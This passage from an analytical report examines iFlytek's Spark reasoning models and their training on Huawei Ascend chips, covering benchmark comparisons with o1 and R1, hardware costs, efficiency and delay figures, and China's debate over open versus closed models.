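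The same point complicates the story of the returning customers, whom iFlytek neither named nor counted. iFlytek said they had come for professional solutions, which need not mean that they chose Spark, and in the same answer said it was actively embracing open-source and third-party models. It also reported a 48 percent rise in its pipeline of important government and business deals, not all of which would be signed.

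iFlytek's record in tenders is firmer evidence of demand. In 2024 it led the market with 91 large-model contracts worth 848 million yuan. In 2025 it again came first in both number and value among tenders from state-owned enterprises, and it said its contracts there were worth more than those of the next five companies combined. State-owned enterprises clearly wanted iFlytek's products, and R1 did not destroy that business. But the company already led the market before R1 existed, so its lead in 2025 is weak evidence that customers tried open models and came back. The contract totals also do not show which model customers ended up using.

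The remaining argument is that there is a firm need for a closed model on Chinese chips, but a model does not have to be closed to use Chinese chips. State buyers had strong reasons to want Chinese hardware, especially after Washington restricted sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip for the Chinese market, that April. However, they could run DeepSeek on Chinese hardware, and TeleChat2 showed that a company could train a model on Chinese chips and still publish the weights. iFlytek's use of Chinese chips counts in its favour, but it gives buyers no reason to prefer a closed model.

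### Openness as China's gain

Lou Qinjian, the spokesman for the legislature in which Liu sat, took nearly the opposite view. At a press conference on 4 March 2025, he praised DeepSeek for spreading AI around the world through open sharing, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek's progress shows China tech's inclusiveness* (2025). He compared closed development to Symbian, a once-dominant phone operating system that declined, and open development to Android and ARM. When a reporter asked whether he used DeepSeek, he said he did.

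The comparison is imperfect. ARM licenses its chip designs for a fee, and Symbian failed even though its owners published its code in 2010. Android's history gives Liu some support. After Huawei was placed on the Entity List, it could still use the open part of Android, but it lost Google's apps and services on new phones and had to build replacements.

Wu Yanjun, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, made a more careful case in *DeepSeek引发的AI创新和开源生态发展的思考* (武, 2025). He argued that DeepSeek had made AI less dependent on expensive chips by making training and use cheaper, and that its openness let any industry install the models as needed. This is a direct answer to Liu. If chips are scarce, ten companies waste them by discovering the same technique separately. If one company publishes what it has learned, the others can use their chips to go further.

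R1 was only partly open. *开源大模型DeepSeek 实现三个"首次"* (2025), a Chinese policy brief from April, cites the standard of the Open Source Initiative, an American non-profit, which requires complete code, published parameters and transparency about training data. DeepSeek did not release R1's training data, so other companies could run and adapt the model but not reproduce it exactly. The brief nonetheless recommends that China use the spread of open models to make AI cheaper and more widely available.

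That September, Kai-Fu Lee predicted that in ten years people would say DeepSeek had kept China from falling behind the United States by starting an era of open source, more than through its technical abilities alone. According to gmt8press' *Li Kaifu* (2025), he explained that after DeepSeek, many other Chinese companies opened their models and competed on both openness and speed.

Events over the following year confirmed the second part of his claim. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026) described open release as the dominant approach among Chinese AI organisations. Moonshot, Zhipu (by then called Z.ai) and MiniMax had released strong open models, and companies such as Xiaomi and the delivery service Meituan had begun to train their own once cheap reasoning models were available. By mid-2025 developers had built more than 113,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen.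 Hugging Face runs the main site for sharing open models, so it benefits from this trend, but the releases are public. It is harder to establish whether openness kept China from falling behind, because the same companies also gained engineers, money and experience that year.

iFlytek did not follow them by making open release its main strategy. At its April 2026 briefing it described a platform with Spark at the centre, which also brought in the best open-source models from around the world and closed models that it could reach over the internet. It kept its own industry models for education and medicine, and set itself the rule that they must beat anything a competitor could make by training a leading open model on specialist data. Open models had become both part of what iFlytek sold and the standard that Spark had to exceed. The company still based its claim to be different on training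 with Chinese chips, and it disputed press reports that DeepSeek had done the same with its new V4 model.

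## Spark X1 on Huawei chips: results, costs and delays, 2025 to 2026

In February 2025, a month after releasing the first Spark X1, iFlytek promised to raise the model to o1's level. It improved X1's mathematics on 3 March and its general abilities, such as writing and answering factual questions, on 20 April. The upgraded X1 matched o1 and R1 in overall performance, according to a company statement quoted in The Star's *No need for Nvidia*. This time iFlytek published scores, in its slides for an investor briefing on 22 April (科大讯飞, *2024年年度暨2025年第一季度业绩说明会*, 2025).

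| Test | Spark X1 | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| iFlytek's own: text generation | 87.5 | 84.7 | 87.8 |
| iFlytek's own: language understanding | 86.9 | 85.6 | 87.0 |
| iFlytek's own: knowledge | 86.5 | 86.1 | 85.7 |
| iFlytek's own: logical reasoning | 81.2 | 79.6 | 81.8 |
| iFlytek's own: mathematics | 89.7 | 84.6 | 89.5 |
| iFlytek's own: coding | 80.7 | 81.2 | 81.4 |
| Public: MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 82.7 | 83.1 | 84.0 |
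| Public: AIME 2025 | 73.3 | 79.5 | 70.0 |
| Public: AIME 2024 | 76.7 | 74.4 | 79.8 |
| Public: MATH-500 | 97.7 | 96.4 | 97.3 |
| Public: AGI-Eval (exam questions) | 90.5 | 85.4 | 90.2 |
| Public: HumanEval-X (coding) | 91.3 | 90.4 | 91.5 |

On iFlytek's own tests, X1 beat o1 at everything except coding but beat R1 only in knowledge and mathematics. On the six public tests, it beat o1 on four and R1 on three. R1's average is 0.1 points higher than X1's in both halves of the table, so "matched" is a fair summary of the scores.

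Some of the differences mean very little. The AIME has 30 problems a year across two papers, so each problem is worth 3.3 points. X1's 73.3 on AIME 2025 is one more correct answer than R1's 70.0 (22 against 21). iFlytek took its own test questions mainly from requests people had sent to Spark, so they are realistic but probably also close to what its engineers had tuned the model for.

On 25 July iFlytek upgraded X1 again and compared it with o3, OpenAI's successor to o1. According to iFlytek's August slides, X1 beat o3 on three of six internal tests and three of five public ones, but lost both coding tests. Its AIME 2025 score rose to 86.7, or 26 of 30 problems, but was only 47.0 when it answered without a long chain of thought. iFlytek also reported a hallucination rate of 2.4 percent on Vectara's public set of documents, compared with 6.8 percent for o3. If that figure is accurate, it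 is an advantage over R1, which had done badly on Vectara's test.

The outside evidence is more limited. In June 2025 several Chinese news outlets gave language models that year's college entrance examination. Spark came first in two comparisons of Chinese essays, with 53 points out of 60 from one set of judges and 43 from another, a gap that suggests the grading was inconsistent. In a mathematics test by the technology site IT之家, Spark and DeepSeek both scored above 140 out of 150, ahead of o3. The results suggest that X1 was competitive at school-level work, but iFlytek chose which ones to put in its slides.

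### A tenth of the size

iFlytek stressed that X1 achieved these results with a tenth as many parameters as R1. That describes the memory they need, not the arithmetic, since R1 uses only 37 billion parameters per token and X1 all 70 billion.

Because X1 uses less memory, customers need fewer cards to run it. It needed only four Ascend 910B cards, an eighth of the hardware for R1, according to iFlytek's record of the April 2025 briefing. At 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, X1's weights occupy 140 GB and R1's 1,342 GB. Each card holds 64 GB, so the weights alone need at least three cards for X1 and 21 for R1. Engineers also need memory for the text in progress and usually install cards in standard groups, which brings the totals to four and 32.

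With 8-bit weights, X1 shrinks to 70 GB and R1 to 671 GB. Two cards could then hold X1 and 16 could hold R1, still a ratio of one to eight. If a customer compressed R1 but left X1 at 16 bits, X1 would need four cards to R1's 16, or a quarter as many. DeepSeek trained and published R1 in FP8, an 8-bit format that the 910B does not support, so the customer would have to convert R1's weights to 8-bit integers.

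The advantage is also greatest when few people use the model at once. iFlytek said a server could handle three times as many simultaneous requests with X1, but only for small-scale use. With hundreds of users, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, which favours R1.

iFlytek claimed an even larger hardware saving for adapting the models to an industry, with 16 cards for X1 against 256 for R1. The usual training method needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because it stores gradients and running averages as well as weights. That comes to 1,120 GB for X1, already more than the 1,024 GB on 16 cards, so iFlytek must have used a memory-saving technique, such as adjusting only part of the model. It did not say whether its figure for R1 assumed the same.

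### Why training on Ascend is harder

Running a finished model on a new chip is much easier than training a model there. Training uses more kinds of operators, and a slight numerical error in one can spoil weeks of work. According to its April 2025 slides, iFlytek rewrote or tuned more than 150 operators and solved more than 500 basic hardware and software problems while optimising its first Ascend cluster in 2024.

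Other limits are in the chip itself. iFlytek's record of its April 2026 briefing lists the 910B with 64 GB of memory and 1.6 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, compared with 141 GB and 4.8 terabytes per second for Nvidia's H200. Bandwidth matters because a model generates one token at a time and must read its active weights from memory for each one. Four 910B cards can read X1's 140 GB of weights about 46 times a second, which limits a single conversation to about 46 tokens per second. Four H200s would allow about 137. Serving many conversations together lets them share each read, but reinforcement learning requires the model to generate enormous numbers of long attempts, so bandwidth becomes a limit again.

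The links between chips are another weakness. iFlytek said the 910B's communication design made it five times slower than the H200 at generating attempts during the training of agents, systems that use tools to carry out long tasks. The lack of FP8 is also a disadvantage, because 8-bit numbers take half the memory of 16-bit ones and suitable chips multiply them about twice as fast. The 910B also could not run DualPipe, DeepSeek's method for letting chips calculate while they exchange data.

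### The efficiency figures

Liu and iFlytek have given several figures for training efficiency, the speed of a Chinese cluster as a percentage of a comparable Nvidia one.

| Date | Efficiency | Nvidia chip | Task | Speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 90% | Not given | Not given | Liu |
| April 2025 | From 55% to 85% | A100 | Training Spark on the 910B | iFlytek |
| April 2025 | From 30–50% to 85–95% | A100 | General and o1-style models | iFlytek |
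| June 2025 | From 25% to 73% | A800 | Reasoning model | Liu |
| April 2026 | From 30% to 84% | A800 | Reinforcement learning with long chains of thought | iFlytek |
| April 2026 | From 30% to 93% | A800 | Full training of a mixture of experts | iFlytek |
| April 2026 | From 20% to 90% (estimate) | A800 | Long-text training of a 30-billion-parameter model | iFlytek |

The A800 is a version of the A100 that Nvidia made for China, with slower links between chips. A Chinese cluster should therefore compare at least as well with the A800 as with the A100. But in April 2025 iFlytek claimed at least 85 percent of the A100's performance, and two months later Liu claimed only 73 percent of the A800's. The most likely explanation is that the April figures included ordinary pre-training, while Liu's figure was for reinforcement learning.

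The figures of 73 percent from June 2025 and 84 percent from April 2026 are the most comparable, because they involve the same chip and nearly the same task. But the starting point changed from 25 to 30 percent, so iFlytek may have measured them differently. The 90 percent figure from 2024 isn't comparable with any of the others.

A high percentage also doesn't mean parity with American companies. The A100 dates from 2020, and Nvidia's H100 has about three times its peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic. On that basis, 84 percent of an A800's speed is roughly a quarter of an H100's.

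### The delays

Liu has been fairly open about the delays this causes. Jiang's *Tech war* reports him saying that Chinese chips could add three months to the development of a model. His other admissions about delays refer to slightly different things.

| Date | Delay | What it measures | Speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2–3 months | How far Spark's new versions trail the leaders | iFlytek |
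| June 2025 | 3 months | Extra development time | Liu |
| April 2026 | 3–6 months | Adapting each new algorithm to Chinese chips | iFlytek |
| October 2026 | About 9 months | Training a major version, before recent improvements | Liu |

The last row comes from a remark at the launch of Spark X2.6, a later flagship. Jiemian's *要“用得起”也要“用得好”* (2026) quotes Liu as saying that iFlytek had often needed a year to train a major version, while others needed three months, but that it had since made training four times faster. 澎湃新闻's *科大讯飞发布端云一体星火X2.6及系列产品，推动全国产AI迈向规模化应用* (2026) reports the fourfold gain for training on very long texts, which is only part of the work, so the remark does not show that the gap has closed completely.

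The delay probably grew, though it would be too simple to conclude that it tripled. In April 2025 iFlytek told investors that computing power was no longer an obstacle to its development. But optimising the chips for one kind of model had not prepared them for the next, and a year later the company said that the 910B had caused great difficulty in training new models, because agents needed much longer texts and more attempts.

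The financial cost is harder to isolate. iFlytek said in April 2025 that one training run cost about as much as DeepSeek's V3, and it again expected state support to limit its own spending on computing. In the first half of 2025, it spent 82 million yuan more on Spark's core technology than a year earlier, and 340 million yuan more on marketing its consumer devices. iFlytek's 2025 annual report lists 636 million yuan of government subsidies among its one-off items. Excluding all one-off items, profit was 264 million yuan.

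In the first nine months of 2026, iFlytek lost 763 million yuan on the same measure, according to 华尔街见闻's *科大讯飞：2026年第三季度净利润2.26亿元，同比增长31.05%*. Many things besides chips affect that figure, but 唐辰同学's DoNews column *刘庆峰交出科大讯飞半张AI答卷* (2026) connects the months of adaptation to research spending of about 25 percent of revenue, compared with 15 to 20 percent at most listed Chinese software companies. Liu told investors in April 2026 that he felt "a bit sorry" about the share price and had to explain clearly to them the logic of taking the hard road with Chinese chips.

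### The bet on a cut-off

iFlytek had explained that logic a year earlier. If the United States completely cut off advanced chips, competitors would lose the benefit of Nvidia hardware, and the extra time and money that iFlytek had spent would become an advantage. For a company on the Entity List, it was only partly a free choice.

American policy has since moved in both directions. Nvidia announced that H20 sales would resume three months after the restrictions of April 2025. Chinese regulators then summoned the company over possible security risks in the chip. In December, President Trump said he would allow sales of the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers. By October 2026, the industry analyst Liu Dingding was again describing American restrictions as tightening, in Global Times' *Chinese tech company unveils new AI model based on fully domestic computing* (2026).

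A complete cut-off would help iFlytek less than the company argues. Competitors could keep using the Nvidia chips they already owned, probably for years, while they learned to train on Ascend. iFlytek's experience would save it some of that effort, but much of the work went into tools and operators that Huawei can offer to other customers. Liu now presents the company as less tied to one side. In China Daily's *Applications drive iFlytek's smart tech expansion* (2026), he acknowledged that the United States still led in computing infrastructure, and said that overseas developers and governments chose iFlytek because its system could train on both Nvidia and Chinese platforms.

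### The "only developer" claim

Other Chinese developers had already trained large models on domestic chips when Liu, in his June 2025 statement, called iFlytek probably "the only Chinese AI model developer that insisted on using domestic chips". In April 2025, the Huawei paper *Pangu Ultra* described a dense model with 135 billion parameters, trained on 8,192 Ascend chips. In May, Huawei's *Pangu Ultra MoE* described a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters, trained on about 6,000 Ascend chips. China Telecom's TeleChat2 was older than both.

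The annual report for 2025 makes a narrower claim, that Spark is the only "mainstream" general model trained entirely on Chinese chips. It defines a mainstream model as one in the top ten for either app downloads or share of tenders. This could exclude technically strong models with few direct users. At the April 2026 briefing, however, the company dropped the qualification and said that only iFlytek in China had really completed such training. Liu Qingfeng and Liu Cong, who heads the research institute, both attended, but the record doesn't show who made the claim.

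The broad version of the claim was wrong by then. Besides Huawei's models and TeleChat2, there was Zhipu's GLM-Image, released in January 2026, which Zhipu said it had trained entirely on Ascend, although it generates images and doesn't compete directly with Spark. In November China Telecom released the weights of Xing4.1-Preview, a language model with 285 billion parameters. According to two ITBear科技资讯 articles, it was trained entirely on Ascend (*中国电信开源285B大模型 全流程国产昇腾训练*, 2026), using 8,192 cards (*中国电信开源2850亿参数模型 8192张昇腾完成训练*, 2026). China Telecom also sells to the state, so even the narrow claim may not stay true for long.

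iFlytek had a better point about DeepSeek. At the same briefing it disputed reports that DeepSeek had trained V4 on Ascend. It said that DeepSeek had used Nvidia chips for training and had only adapted the finished model to run on Huawei's. iFlytek gave no evidence, but it works closely with Huawei and may well have known. The distinction is also sound, and Liu returned to it in October, when he said that only a company that trained its own model on Chinese chips was truly independent.

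Global Times reports that a team led by the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute has since completed post-training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro on Huawei's Ascend 910C, a later chip than the 910B. Post-training refines an existing model and takes far less computing than building one, so this does not contradict iFlytek's account of how DeepSeek made V4, but it does show that the skills needed to train models on Ascend are spreading.

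### From X1.5 to X2.6

iFlytek gave up the dense design that had made X1 easy to install. X1.5, released in November 2025, was the company's first reasoning model to use a mixture of experts. The annual report says that it matched leading models with half as many parameters, and that it reached more than 95 percent of GPT-5's performance across some 130 languages. X2 followed shortly before the Chinese New Year of 2026. iFlytek said it equalled the best international models in general chat, mathematics and reasoning, but did not say the same of agents or large programming projects.

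In April 2026, iFlytek released X2-flash, a closed 30-billion-parameter model for agents that it had trained on Huawei's 910B chips. To handle long texts, the company used sparse attention, a method published by its competitor DeepSeek in which the model uses only the most relevant earlier tokens. iFlytek said X2-flash beat an Alibaba model of similar size and used less than a third as many tokens as Zhipu's much larger GLM-5.1.

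iFlytek was waiting for Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 950, which has more memory and bandwidth, for a full-sized flagship model. It expected to release a model in October 2026 that would be China's first flagship on that platform to match the world's most advanced mainstream models. By August the goal was more modest. Wu Xiaoru, the company's president, promised a model that would be in China's first tier for coding and value for money, and would lead those trained on Chinese chips, according to 第一财经's *科大讯飞将于今年全球1024开发者节推出全新主力通用大模型* (2026). An interim version, X2.5, came out on 7 September, according to LLM Reference's *Spark X2.5 293B* (2026).

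Liu presented the flagship, X2.6, on 22 October, as scheduled. It has 293 billion parameters, uses 30 billion per token and accepts up to a million tokens of text. It does less than half as much arithmetic per token as X1 but needs much more memory. Its 16-bit weights take up 586 GB, so storing them requires ten 910B cards.

iFlytek trained X2.6 entirely on Chinese chips, according to 华龙网's *从科大讯飞“1024”开发者节 看全国产AI的技术跃迁和落地实践* (2026), which describes a cluster built with Huawei on Ascend. Neither 华龙网 nor Global Times mentions the 950 in its account of the launch. 澎湃新闻 describes how engineers worked around limited memory and bandwidth, the very problems that the 950 was supposed to ease. The model therefore arrived on time, but probably without the chip on which iFlytek had based its forecast.

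The launch also did not settle whether X2.6 matches the best models. iFlytek said it was comparable to leading systems on several benchmarks, but Global Times gives no scores. It reports that Liu said the model did better in real use than on public tests, and that iFlytek released X2.6 openly, so outsiders can check its performance.

iFlytek has published detailed results for a much smaller model, *Spark-X2.5-4B*, which has four billion parameters and can run on a laptop or a robot. In the company's own comparison, it beat Alibaba's nine-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 on six of eight agent tests. Developers downloaded it 2.56 million times in its first month, according to 华龙网.
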